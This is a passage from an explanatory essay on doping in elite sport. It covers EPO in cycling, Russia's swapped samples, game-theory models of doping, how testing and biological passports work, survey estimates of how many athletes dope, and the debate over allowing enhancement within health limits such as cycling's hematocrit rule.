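Many riders learned about EPO when they began losing to others who used it. Marty and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a gifted amateur turned professional and found that riders he used to match were now much faster. He soon realized that training and diet didn't explain the difference, and that he had to dope or fall behind. A 1994 report estimated that 60 to 80 percent of professionals in Italy used EPO, and some riders later put the share across the sport above 90 percent. Riders who dope may overestimate how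 many others do, but race results also point to very widespread use. Of the 21 top-three places in the Tour de France from 1999 to 2005, 20 went to riders with links to likely doping, according to USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility* (2012).

The few riders who refused to dope and left the sport usually had something else to do, such as a career that used their university degree. Many others came from poorer backgrounds and had less appealing alternatives. Staying in the sport while refusing to dope could be unpleasant. One rider who would not dope with his team found that his teammates had orders to ride against him in the next race. Christophe Bassons spoke publicly about doping during the 1999 Tour de France, which effectively ended his career.

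EPO also thickens the blood, which can cause clots, strokes and heart failure. Former riders remembered getting up at night to pedal a stationary bicycle to keep their blood moving. Journalists linked 18 deaths among European cyclists in the late 1980s to EPO, and another estimate put the number of suspected deaths at about 20, but these links are unproven. Blood transfusions carried risks too. Jesús Manzano began shivering after receiving 125 milliliters from an unlabeled, badly stored bag, and said that half a liter would have killed him.

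Police first seriously disrupted the doping race in 1998, when French officers found 234 doses of EPO, along with growth hormone and testosterone, in a Festina team car. Before then, a doctor on the U.S. Postal Service team had handed out EPO in water bottles marked with each rider's name and dose. Afterward, riders became more secretive, and several team managers still expected them to dope but left them to arrange it with outside doctors. When a test for EPO seemed imminent in 2000, the Postal team switched to blood transfusions. Others took EPO in doses too small for the new test to detect.

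Doping became less attractive because police carried out more raids, sponsors and German television withdrew, and the biological passport began tracking each rider's blood values in 2008. By 2015 riders thought doping gained them only 3 to 5 percent, which gave clean riders a better chance. Nobody could say how many had stopped. One insider told the commission that 20 percent of the field still doped, while another said 90 percent.

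### Russia's protected samples

Russian officials concentrated on making positive tests disappear. Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, exposed the scheme, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed the Canadian sports lawyer Richard McLaren to investigate. McLaren had only 57 days to finish his first report before the 2016 Summer Olympics (WADA, 2016), so the agency gave him more time to identify athletes who might have benefited from the cover-up.

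In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, McLaren (2016) found an institutional doping conspiracy in Russia that lasted from 2011 to 2015. Phillips (2016), summarizing the findings for Reuters in *Russian doping conspiracy benefited over 1,000 competitors*, reported that it covered more than 30 sports and had the sports ministry's backing. Russia's secret service had devised a way to open "tamper-proof" sample bottles, which let officials swap the contents. The weightlifting federation's summary, *McLaren Report Part 2* (IWF, 2016), lists the 2012 London Olympics, the 2013 athletics championships in Moscow and the 2014 Sochi Olympics among the events affected.

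The 1,000 athletes include everyone who was involved in the concealment or benefited from it. A swapped sample shows that someone feared a positive test, but not that the athlete chose the drug or knew what it was. McLaren traced samples rather than careers or medical histories, so his investigation can't show how much the drugs improved results, what happened to athletes who refused them, or how many athletes damaged their health. The protection probably helped athletes, because those whose samples will be swapped can keep taking detectable steroids for longer, whereas East German athletes had to stop before a competition.

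Russia was continuing an older race in 2011, since Soviet athletes had used steroids in the 1970s. Rivals learned of the cover-up from insiders because officials had corrupted the tests. McLaren, as quoted by IBTimes UK, said that it "continued after the Sochi Winter Olympics games", which Russia hosted. Public exposure disrupted it more than routine testing had.

### Choice, pressure and coercion

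Athletes may dope because they want to win, because their rivals dope, because an employer expects it, or because someone forces or tricks them. The American cyclist Lance Armstrong, who finished first in seven Tours de France from 1999 to 2005, chose fairly freely. His rivals were doping too, but nobody above him demanded that he dope. He was a part owner of his team, had a say in hiring, and paid more than a million dollars to the doctor Michele Ferrari, who planned his doping. He said his team "had one goal and one ambition", which was to win the Tour.

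USADA, the American anti-doping agency, banned Armstrong for life in 2012. Its decision relied on sworn statements from more than two dozen people, including 11 former teammates. Armstrong turned down a hearing, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and riders who had also doped could hope for lighter penalties if they cooperated. Still, the accounts are largely consistent, and Swiss bank records confirm the payments to Ferrari.

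Armstrong's teammate Michael Barry said he had accepted that he could not keep up with his rivals without drugs. Race results are enough to create this kind of pressure, even when no one threatens the athlete.

In 2002 Armstrong called Christian Vande Velde to a meeting with Ferrari and told him that he had to follow Ferrari's doping program "to the letter" if he wanted to stay on the team. Vande Velde increased his drug use. This pressure from his employer was less extreme than physical force, because he could have left, but it was worse than ordinary competition. Although a rider has no right to win races, he does have a reasonable claim to keep his job without breaking the rules of his sport.

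One rider could face several pressures. David Zabriskie had seen cycling as a refuge from drugs. When the team director, Johan Bruyneel, urged him to take EPO, Zabriskie looked to his teammate Barry for support, but Barry had already decided to use it and agreed that it was necessary for success. The team doctor injected both of them in Barry's apartment, and Zabriskie cried in his room that night.

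In East Germany, the people in charge of sport sometimes coerced athletes by refusing to let them quit. Gymnastics History's *Blue Pills and Broken Spines* (2025) describes a gymnast who wanted to stop. After a series of individual meetings, her trainers, physiotherapists and officials met with her together and told her that she couldn't. Her parents, who were part of the sports system, did not support her either.

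Other athletes did not choose to dope because they did not know they were doing it. East German coaches told adolescents that steroids were vitamin pills, watched them swallow the tablets and forbade them to tell their parents. Franke told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that young athletes' only instructions were to take "one blue one, one yellow one and so forth." Cyclists were deceived too, though they were adults who knew that doping was common. When a Postal team doctor first gave Tyler Hamilton testosterone, the doctor told him, "this is not doping, this is for your health." Team doctors also injected riders with substances they refused to identify.

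Even East Germany's program relied on incentives as well as force. Weightlifters usually knew they were taking steroids. Success brought higher salaries and permission to travel abroad, so top athletes and their coaches wanted more than the official dose, and a black market developed. Coaches of children as young as nine also tried to buy the drugs, and those children can hardly have weighed the benefits against the risks.

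The insurance analyst whose colleagues take stimulants is in Barry's position. If the manager made the drug a condition of keeping the job, the analyst would be in Vande Velde's position. If the colleagues all promised to abstain, that could relieve the pressure from them, but it would do little about a manager who insists on the drug.

### How well the models fit

Cycling in the 1990s resembles Haugen's original game. EPO offered a large advantage, and with no test for it, the expected sanction was far too small to deter its use. The model predicts that nearly everyone would dope, and most riders apparently did. Racing clean became more realistic as the gain from doping shrank and the risk grew, which is also consistent with the model.

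Leadbetter's version, in which athletes can stay out of the contest, fits the riders who left. But to leave, riders often needed another way to earn a living as well as strong objections to doping.

The simple games are less useful for predicting what happens after a new test, because Ada and Bea only choose whether to take a single drug. The Postal team had several drugs, and a better test for one made another more attractive. A higher chance of catching EPO users therefore did not reduce doping by as much as one would expect from the model.

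A team can also undo the effect of a sanction. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and an expected sanction of 60, both skiers stay clean. Now suppose each skier's team imposes a penalty of 20 on her if she refuses to dope. Against a clean rival, staying clean is worth 30 and doping is worth 40. Against a doped rival, staying clean is worth −20 and doping is worth −10. Doping is again the better choice in both cases, although the drug, the prize and the test have not changed.

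The result changes even more when someone other than the athlete decides whether to dope. Suppose nobody tests, but the drug does harm that Ada counts as a loss of 60. She would stay clean whatever Bea did, because doping could raise her expected winnings by only 50. An official who receives a bonus of 20 when Ada wins, and suffers none of the harm, would dope her whatever Bea did. If Bea's official does the same, each skier's expected payoff falls from 50 to −10. The officials have created a race that the athletes would not have entered, yet each official still expects a bonus of 10, the same as if both skiers had stayed clean. East Germany's program was more successful than that for years, partly because many of its rivals did not dope women as systematically.

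States could also lower the probability of detection, which the models treat as fixed. East German officials kept athletes home if they would fail a test, and Russian officials swapped their athletes' samples. An athlete protected in this way faces a much smaller expected sanction than a rival from a country with honest testing. This resembles Brachner's game, in which only the athlete with the lighter penalty dopes. To that extent, Russia's scheme was more a way to gain a one-sided advantage than part of a race, because the advantage from doping cancels out only if rivals dope too.

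Doctors had different incentives. A doctor whose clients race each other collects fees from all of them, even if their advantages cancel out. In 2006, Spanish police raided the home of the doctor Eufemiano Fuentes and found more than 200 bags of blood, and investigators connected about 60 professional cyclists to the case. One rider told Marty and colleagues that he had paid Fuentes more than 30,000 euros in two years.

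## What anti-doping enforcement has achieved

Much of the disruption to the doping arms races in cycling and Russia came from police raids, sponsors and insiders. Routine testing reaches far more athletes, but its effect is harder to judge. Laboratories find a prohibited substance in fewer than 1 in 100 samples, while surveys suggest that a larger share of elite athletes dope, though researchers disagree about how much larger.

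### From the rulebook to the ban

Most of international sport has agreed to apply the World Anti-Doping Code. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains the Code and checks compliance, but sports federations, national agencies and event organizers do most of the testing. Most American professional leagues are not bound by the Code and test players under agreements with their unions. A new version of the Code takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026), WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it.

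WADA updates its list of prohibited substances and methods every year. To be listed, a substance normally has to meet two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". Steroids and EPO are banned at all times, but cannabis and most stimulants are banned only in competition. An athlete who needs a listed drug for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs programs for more than 80 partners, reports that it handled 892 of these applications in 2025 (ITA, 2026).

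Steroids taken in training can leave the body before a competition, so testers also need to find athletes at home. Leading athletes therefore report where they will be, including an hour each day when testers can reach them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation, according to a Chronicle.lu report on Luxembourg's program.

When a tester arrives, the athlete gives blood or urinates while the tester watches, then divides the urine between two bottles labeled with a number instead of a name. The laboratory analyzes the first bottle. If it finds a prohibited substance or traces of a prohibited method, it reports an adverse analytical finding, and the athlete can ask the laboratory to analyze the second bottle. Laboratories can keep samples for up to ten years and test them again with better techniques.

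Some drugs are much easier to detect than others. Synthetic EPO closely resembles the hormone the body makes, so laboratories must tell them apart by small differences in charge or size. Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, note that kidney disease or hard exercise can change the urine enough to produce odd results. One long-acting form of EPO barely enters the urine, so testers need blood to detect it.

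The athlete biological passport is a record of an athlete's blood and steroid values over time, used to look for the effects of doping. One measure, the OFF-score, combines hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, with the share of red blood cells that are newly made. The score is *H* − 60√*R*, where *H* is hemoglobin in grams per liter and *R* is the percentage of new red cells.

A cyclist might usually have a hemoglobin level of 150 and 1 percent new cells, for a score of 90. If the cyclist takes EPO and then stops, the extra red cells remain in the blood and the body makes fewer new ones. Hemoglobin might then be 165, with 0.36 percent new cells, raising the score to 129. A computer compares the new score with the range it predicts for this cyclist, and experts then consider whether altitude or illness could explain the jump. Chlebowska and colleagues judge that the passport helps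 catch athletes who take very small doses, but it doesn't identify the drug.

Athletes are responsible for whatever is in their bodies, even if they didn't know it was there. How careful they were affects the length of the ban, which is usually four years for deliberate use of a drug such as EPO. They also lose their results and prizes from the period concerned. Cases involving international athletes can be appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland, while national cases usually go to a domestic tribunal first.

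### Why a positive rate is not a doping rate

Worldwide, 0.78 percent of samples produced adverse findings in 2024, according to WADA figures in the *Activity Report* for 2025 from AFLD, France's anti-doping agency. The rate has changed little. WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2023) puts it at 0.97 percent in 2019 and 0.67 percent in 2020, when the number of samples fell by almost half. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report* gives a rate of 0.80 percent of 288,865 samples for 2023, which is about 2,300 findings.

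National rates differ far more. The figures for India come from Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025), and those for China from Srivastava (2025), in *India tops world body's doping numbers again*:

| National agency, 2024 | Samples | Adverse findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7,113 | 260 | 3.7% |
| France | 12,346 | 93 | 0.75% |
| China | 24,214 | 43 | 0.18% |

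India's rate is about 20 times China's, but Indian athletes aren't necessarily 20 times as likely to dope, because the rate also depends on whom the testers choose, when they arrive and what their laboratories can detect.

Suppose one country has 1,000 athletes, 200 of whom dope. Testers test each athlete once, at predictable times, and catch 3 percent of the dopers. That gives six positives, a rate of 0.6 percent. A second country also has 1,000 athletes, but only 100 dope, and its testers follow up tips and suspicious blood values. They collect 1,000 samples, 400 of them from dopers, and detect the drug in 10 percent of those 400. That gives 40 positives, a rate of 4 percent, which is nearly seven times the first country's rate even though half as many athletes dope.

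French results show how much targeting can matter. In 2025, AFLD ordered 47 testing assignments based on tips and other intelligence. These produced six adverse findings and five other violations, such as refusing a test, or roughly one violation for every four assignments. Across the whole annual program, fewer than one sample in a hundred was positive. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because an assignment can involve several samples, but the gap is very large.

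Some adverse findings are not doping cases. In 2025, AFLD closed 25 cases without further action, 16 of them because the athlete had a valid medical exemption. Adverse findings are also counted per sample, and many athletes give several. ITA collected 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes in 2025, an average of about 2.4 each, so the share of athletes who test positive in a year can be higher than the share of samples that test positive.

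The Athletics Integrity Unit, which polices international track and field, moved India into its highest risk category in 2026. Its chair, David Howman, said the quality of India's domestic anti-doping program was "simply not proportionate to the doping risk", according to The Pioneer's *India remains on top in June list of global doping offenders* (2026). Weak testing usually misses dopers, so India's high positive rate probably reflects a serious problem. China's low rate is harder to interpret, since its athletes could be clean or its dopers could know how to pass the tests.

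India's adverse findings fell from 260 in 2024 to 131 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *India records 78 doping cases as of mid-July* (2026). This may mean that fewer athletes doped, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many samples the agency took and from whom.

### Asking athletes in secret

In 2011 WADA invited researchers to develop surveys that could estimate how many athletes dope. Few dopers would admit it on an ordinary questionnaire, so the researchers used a randomized response survey, which adds chance to the answers. This makes it possible to estimate the overall doping rate without exposing any individual. They surveyed 2,167 athletes at the athletics World Championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

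*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact wording of the questions. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell between the 11th and the 31st, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", so they could not know which question the athlete had answered.

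Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 550 answer "yes". About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, so about 400 athletes should get the harmless question, and about half of them, 200, should say "yes". The other 350 "yes" answers must come from the 800 athletes who got the doping question, which gives an estimated doping rate of 350/800, or about 44 percent. In general, if a share *y* of all respondents say "yes", the estimate is (*y* − 1/6) ÷ 2/3.

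Those round numbers are close to the actual estimate for the World Championships, which was 43.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 39.4 to 47.9). The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1 percent (52.4 to 61.8). Ulrich's team then checked how the estimates would change if some athletes had guessed or ignored the instructions, and concluded that at least 30 percent of athletes at the World Championships and 45 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. According to Chlebowska and colleagues, only 0.5 percent of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

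Athletes at both events had also answered a second kind of survey. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported its results 11 years later, and they were much lower, at 21.2 percent for the World Championships and 10.6 percent for the Pan-Arab Games.

In this format, athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so clean athletes should report two on average, and doping should raise the average. At the World Championships the average was 1.8, which would imply a negative doping rate.

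Many respondents had clearly not followed the instructions. The screen combined the answers "0" and "5" into one button, so that a count of five would not reveal that an athlete had doped. One athlete in 16 should have pressed that button, however many had doped, but about one in eight did. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that athletes who ignored the instructions chose at random among the three safest-looking buttons: "0 or 5", "1" and "2". On that assumption, 31.9 percent of athletes at the World Championships had ignored the instructions, and the doping estimate rose from below zero to 21.2 percent, with an interval of 9.7 to 32.7.

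The estimates depend heavily on which assumption is used. Other versions of the model gave doping rates of zero or about 1 percent for the World Championships, though they fitted the answers less well. For the Pan-Arab Games, the version that fitted best implied that nobody had doped. Petróczi and colleagues considered that unlikely and used the version that fitted next best.

Ulrich and colleagues responded by comparing the two formats on another question in the Pan-Arab survey, about the use of vitamins, minerals and herbal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. The counting format gave an estimate of 8.6 percent. The yes-or-no format gave about 70 percent, which agrees with other research on elite athletes. If the counting format missed most users of legal supplements, it could easily have missed dopers too.

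They also offered a different explanation for the low counts. Athletes had to keep a running total in their heads, sometimes under stress, and may simply have forgotten some of the true statements. When Ulrich and colleagues assumed that every true statement had the same chance of getting lost, the counting data gave much higher estimates:

| Method | Doping, World Championships | Doping, Pan-Arab Games | Supplements, Pan-Arab Games |
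|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no format | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Counting format, Petróczi and colleagues' model | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Counting format, Ulrich and colleagues' model | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

The estimates in the last row are lower limits, because athletes may have left out their doping as often as they left out a birthday. The data don't settle which model is right, since Ulrich and colleagues' model fits better at the Pan-Arab Games and Petróczi and colleagues' fits better at the World Championships. A model can also fit well when its estimate is wrong. Ulrich and colleagues made up answers for 1,000 hypothetical athletes, 55 percent of whom doped and all of whom forgot a quarter of the true statements. Petróczi and colleagues' model matched those answers almost perfectly but put the doping rate at 11.2 percent.

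Petróczi and colleagues answer the high figures by citing other surveys, most of which put doping in elite sport between 0 and 25 percent. Ulrich and colleagues note that many of those surveys covered regional or national events, where athletes may have less reason to dope. Petróczi and colleagues also describe a survey by James and colleagues that used both formats. The two produced similar estimates for the use of supplements with hormonal effects, at 59 and 63 percent, but very different ones for doping, at 55 and 13 percent. So the counting format can give a believable figure for supplements while its doping figure differs sharply from the other format's.

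Careless guessing cannot easily explain the high figure for the World Championships. If 21.2 percent of athletes had doped and everyone had followed the instructions, about 31 percent would have answered "yes". The published estimate implies that about 46 percent did. Someone who guesses says "yes" half the time, so more than three quarters of the athletes would have had to guess to produce that result. About 22 percent would have been enough if they had all pressed "yes" regardless of the question, but clean athletes had little reason to do that. For that event, an estimate above 30 percent seems more believable than one near 20. Both surveys describe 2011, though, and rates may have changed since.

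*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent American survey, which asked athletes directly about doping. In the spring of 2020, 1,398 athletes, a little over half of those invited, answered anonymous questions about each category on the prohibited list. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent reported using something on the list in the past 12 months without a medical exemption, depending on how the study treated athletes who gave inconsistent answers.

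Much of that was probably not an attempt to win. Cannabis use during competition was the most common, reported by 4.2 percent. Only 1.1 percent reported using anabolic agents such as steroids, and 0.6 percent reported manipulating their blood. Even these small numbers are unreliable, since almost everyone who reported using anabolic agents later answered "never" when asked how often they used them.

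Direct questions probably also lead to underreporting. Petróczi and colleagues cite a German study in which 0.2 percent of elite athletes admitted doping when asked directly, compared with an estimate of 6.8 percent from a randomized survey. *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* cites a meta-analysis that found randomized methods more valid on sensitive topics. The American figure is therefore better treated as a minimum than as evidence against the 2011 estimates, which also came from different athletes.

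Researchers have also used indirect questions to study drug use for mental performance. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a survey of about 3,000 triathletes, in which an estimated 15.1 percent had used illicit or prescription drugs to improve attention, memory or other mental performance within a year. The estimate for physical doping was 13.0 percent. Surveys of the analyst's colleagues would face the same problems of trust and careless answers.

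### Does testing deter doping?

The surveys give a rough idea of how often testing catches dopers. According to Davoren and colleagues, 32 of the 3,229 athletes tested in the United States in 2021 received sanctions, or about 1 percent. If the doping rate was still between 6.5 and 9.2 percent, that is one sanction for every seven to nine dopers. The share of dopers sanctioned would be lower if many athletes concealed their drug use in the survey. At the 2011 World Championships, comparing test results with survey results implies that one or two in every hundred dopers tested positive at the event. Athletes also faced other tests during the year, so their total risk of being caught was higher. A low chance of detection can still deter doping if the penalty is large enough, so these ratios don't show that testing fails.

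The clearest sign of change is the sharp fall in women's throwing results after out-of-competition testing began in 1989. Officials did not change the women's javelin until 1999, so a new javelin can't explain the earlier fall in javelin distances. The women's world records in the shot put and discus, set in 1987 and 1988, stood for more than 35 years, while men broke their records from that era in 2021 and 2024. Steroids help women more than men because women naturally have much less testosterone, so one would expect this pattern if heavy steroid use had declined.

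Testing may not be the only reason throwers stopped reaching the old marks, because the state programs that had produced many of the best throwers ended when East Germany and the Soviet Union collapsed. But the end of those programs doesn't explain why no other country's throwers reached those marks in the following decades. Out-of-competition tests may have made it too risky to take doses as large as those of the 1980s, even if many athletes continued to take smaller ones.

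Cycling offers similar evidence. Extreme values in riders' blood became less common after the UCI introduced the passport in 2008. This could be because riders stopped doping, or because they learned to take doses small enough to keep their values within the expected range. The blood values can't show which, since riders know the passport measures them. Riders' own impression that doping gained them much less by 2015 than in the 1990s helps a little in answering that question.

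If they were roughly right, enforcement helped even if the number of dopers barely changed, because clean riders were at less of a disadvantage and smaller doses probably do less harm. Some of that benefit may have come from police raids and the loss of sponsors rather than from the passport.

A more recent series comes from weightlifting, where the international federation counted 28 adverse findings in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 7 in 2025 (IWF, 2026). Testing hardly changed. The federation collected 3,192 samples in 2023 and 3,324 in 2024 (IWF, 2025), and 3,068 in 2025. The share of samples with adverse findings fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 percent, too large a drop to be chance. This is encouraging for a sport with a long history of steroid use. But the share would also fall if lifters switched to drugs that the tests miss, and there is no matching series of anonymous surveys to rule that out.

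The people who run anti-doping enforcement do not think it has ended doping. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that Bańka compares doping to crime, which societies also fight without expecting to eliminate it. In the same month, November 2026, the world marathon champion Peres Jepchirchir received a three-year ban after admitting that she had used EPO, more than 25 years after laboratories began testing for it. *Doping has not disappeared from the peloton* (Kinsella, 2026) reports that the anti-doping group MPCC called on cycling to "face reality" after comments by the leading rider Tadej Pogačar.

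### Money, mistakes and privacy

Testing is expensive. Ireland's program cost €2.94 million in 2024, up from €2.05 million in 2022, according to The Irish Times (2025). It carried out 2,029 tests, at about €1,450 each including salaries, education and all other expenses. AFLD, the French anti-doping agency, had an operating budget of €11.3 million in 2025, and athletes received or accepted 89 sanctions, or roughly €127,000 per sanction. Cost per sanction is a poor measure of value, because a program that deterred everyone would spend its whole budget without sanctioning anyone.

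The mix of athletes who get caught is more worrying. About three quarters of AFLD's samples came from national- and international-level athletes, but those athletes accounted for only 34 of the agency's 117 new disciplinary cases. They may dope less than amateurs, but they may also have better doctors and know more about how long a drug remains detectable.

Some athletes who are caught never meant to dope. According to Athletics Illustrated, the top tennis players Jannik Sinner and Iga Świątek were banned for three months and one month respectively after positive tests that the authorities traced to accidental contamination. Other athletes take a banned drug because a doctor prescribed it. According to AFLD, France's highest administrative court ruled in three such cases that an athlete without a medical exemption has still committed a violation and must receive a sanction, although the penalty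 can reflect how much the athlete was at fault.

The rule is harsh because almost any doper can blame a contaminated supplement, and many guilty athletes would escape if authorities had to prove intent. But it also burdens athletes who have done nothing wrong. One told Davoren and colleagues, "I am constantly afraid of taking anything", and mentioned common painkillers and eye drops. The new Code includes rules meant to deal better with unintentional doping.

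The passport carries a different risk of error. If its software flagged only the most unusual 1 percent of clean profiles, it would still flag 100 out of 10,000 clean athletes. A flag on its own is therefore weak evidence, and experts have to look for innocent explanations before anyone brings a case.

Athletes also give up a good deal of privacy. Those in a testing pool have to tell the authorities where they will be every day, update this when their plans change, and let a stranger watch them urinate. All of Luxembourg's tests in 2024 came back negative, but Chronicle.lu reports that two athletes were suspended for breaking the whereabouts rules. In the last three months of 2025, British testers carried out 2,151 tests and recorded five adverse findings and ten whereabouts failures, according to UKAD's *UK Anti-Doping concludes 2025 testing programme with over 8,400 tests conducted*.

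The Canadian swimmer Penny Oleksiak accepted a two-year suspension in November 2025 after three whereabouts failures. Athletics Illustrated suggests that such failures usually mean an athlete is dodging tests while doping, but offers no evidence. Some athletes surely do dodge tests, while others forget to update an address. The authorities can't easily tell the two groups apart, but if missed tests had no consequences, dopers could avoid detection by missing them.

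### Who controls the testers

National anti-doping agencies have a conflict of interest, because their own country can lose a medal if an athlete tests positive. East Germany's laboratory and Russia's swapped samples were extreme cases. In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that an independent body take over from the host country's agency in choosing which athletes to test at major events and handling the results (Xinhua, *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events*, 2026).

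The detailed proposals followed in July. Host agencies could still help with logistics and investigations, but their staff should not collect samples from the host country's athletes, according to Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026). The recommendations cover only the Olympics, the Paralympics and senior world championships in Olympic sports, so national agencies would still test their own athletes at home during the months of training when steroids are most useful.

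WADA has its own conflicts of interest, because it is funded by governments and the Olympic movement, whose athletes and events it is supposed to police. The United States has withheld $11.4 million in dues for 2024 through 2026 to protest WADA's handling of 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for the heart drug trimetazidine in January 2021. WADA accepted the explanation that their food had been contaminated, and the swimmers remained eligible for the Tokyo Olympics that year.

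The American government wants an outside audit of WADA before it pays its dues. An audit might reveal whether WADA treated a powerful country too gently, but withholding dues also lets a powerful country pressure the agency over a decision it dislikes. Carveth reports that WADA has already cut some of its planned 2026 research funding, although its board approved a larger budget of $56.3 million for 2027. Better tests depend partly on that research, so the dispute over WADA's fairness could also make anti-doping rules harder to enforce.

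## What happens when enhancement is allowed

Some philosophers would let athletes take drugs that are safe enough instead of trying to catch every doper. *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton, 2004) starts from Haugen's finding that athletes will dope unless the risk of being caught is unrealistically high. It concludes that sports authorities should check whether athletes are healthy enough to compete, whatever drugs they have taken.

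### A health limit in place of a ban

Savulescu and colleagues' main example is EPO, which raises hematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Hematocrit is usually 40 to 50 percent. They cite a study in which men with a hematocrit of 51 percent or more had 2.5 times the usual risk of stroke. They would therefore bar anyone above 50 percent and let everyone else compete, whether their red cell count came from EPO, came from altitude training or was naturally high.

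Success in sport depends a good deal on luck, and also on money. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, an Olympic champion in the 1960s, had a mutation that gave him 40 to 50 percent more red blood cells than average. A tent that simulates high altitude was legal and cost about $7,000, enough to buy nearly five years of the banned drug EPO at the prices Savulescu and colleagues found.

A strict hematocrit limit would probably have excluded Mäntyranta. Savulescu and colleagues reply that if a sport lets someone with a natural hematocrit of 60 percent compete, it should let everyone else raise theirs to 60. They assume, without giving evidence, that a level is as safe for someone who reaches it with a drug as for someone born with it.

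They would still ban drugs that are harmful in themselves, which in 2004 they said included anabolic steroids. Medical Xpress (2015) published a more permissive version, called "physiological doping", that sets a safe limit for testosterone as well as hematocrit.

In *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancement in Sport*, a 2006 submission to the British Parliament, Savulescu and Foddy respond to the worry that legal drugs would put pressure on everyone to take them. They argue that a safe way to perform better is a benefit, and no more coercive than prize money. They point out that elite sport already injures people, with about one new injury per player per season in Australian football. They admit that some athletes would still cheat with unsafe drugs, but expect cheating to give them a smaller advantage. If an honest cyclist has a hematocrit of 43 percent and a cheat has one of 60 percent,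 letting the honest cyclist go up to 50 percent cuts the gap from 17 percentage points to 10.

One objection to a limit on enhancement is that it would redirect the competition rather than end it. Athletes who have all reached the limit on one drug could look for an advantage in another, or find ways to exceed the limit and still pass the test. *Watching risk* (Demas, 2026) argues that open enhancement makes competition depend on access to medical help and on how much risk an athlete will tolerate.

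The skiers Ada and Bea show when a limit could work. Suppose EPO is harmless up to a red-cell level of 50 percent and costs each of them 2, with a prize of 100. If both take it and stay within the limit, each expects 48 instead of 50. If one goes above the limit, she wins unless testers check her on the morning of the race and stop her from starting. Against a rival who respects the limit, her expected prize is 100 multiplied by the chance of escaping a check, so any chance of a check above one half is enough to deter her, even without a fine. Leadbetter considered that rate unattainable for many drug tests, but measuring a skier's red cells is much easier than finding out where they came from.

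Hematocrit is also unusually convenient to limit because it tracks both the benefit and the danger. No single blood value does this for steroids, which can harm the liver, the heart and, in women, the voice. Savulescu and Foddy would prefer drugs that work no better in huge doses than in safe ones. Athletes would then have no reason to exceed the safe dose, but a sport can't count on someone inventing such drugs.

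### Cycling's 50 percent rule

The UCI, cycling's governing body, introduced a hematocrit limit in 1997, when EPO was already widespread and laboratories had no test for it. It began taking blood on the morning of races and barred men above 50 percent and women above 47 percent from competing for 15 days. According to the 2015 report of CIRC, an independent commission, the UCI presented the limit as a health measure, not a penalty for doping.

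*Blood Testing for Professional Cyclists*, a 1997 article, reports that 3 of the 20 riders tested at that year's Paris–Nice race were above the new 50 percent limit and had to stop racing. It also argues for a limit of 52 percent, which would have excluded fewer riders with naturally high values.

The 50 percent limit still left most riders room to use EPO. According to Cyclingnews' *CIRC uncovers serious weaknesses in UCI anti-doping strategy*, an anti-doping expert told the commission that more than 90 percent of riders were naturally at around 42 or 43 percent. One former rider said his colleagues saw the rule as legalizing EPO up to the limit, and that anyone who had not used it before certainly started then. Riders bought centrifuges to check their own blood, and could dilute it with saline if the reading was too high.

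CIRC treats the advantage for riders with low natural values as an unintended consequence, while Savulescu and colleagues would call it a correction of natural inequality. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the choice between them depends on whether a race should reward the body a rider was born with.

The UCI's measurements suggest that the rule lowered the highest values. Zorzoli reports in *Blood Monitoring in Anti-Doping Setting* that riders' average hematocrit fell steadily from 1997 until it began to rise again in 2003. The average could have fallen even if more riders were taking EPO, because one rider coming down from 60 to 49 percent lowers it almost as much as two riders going from 43 to 49 percent raise it. Bjarne Riis had a hematocrit of at least 60 percent around the time he won the 1996 Tour de France, according to a German inquiry that CIRC cites. Saline would also have lowered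 the readings, and the series has no values from before the rule.

Zorzoli's figures for new red cells show that riders later changed how they doped. The number of these cells rises while a rider takes EPO and falls once the rider stops or has a transfusion.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood samples | 1,541 | 2,351 | 2,073 | 2,029 |
| Samples with more than 2.5% new cells | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
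| Samples with less than 0.4% new cells | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

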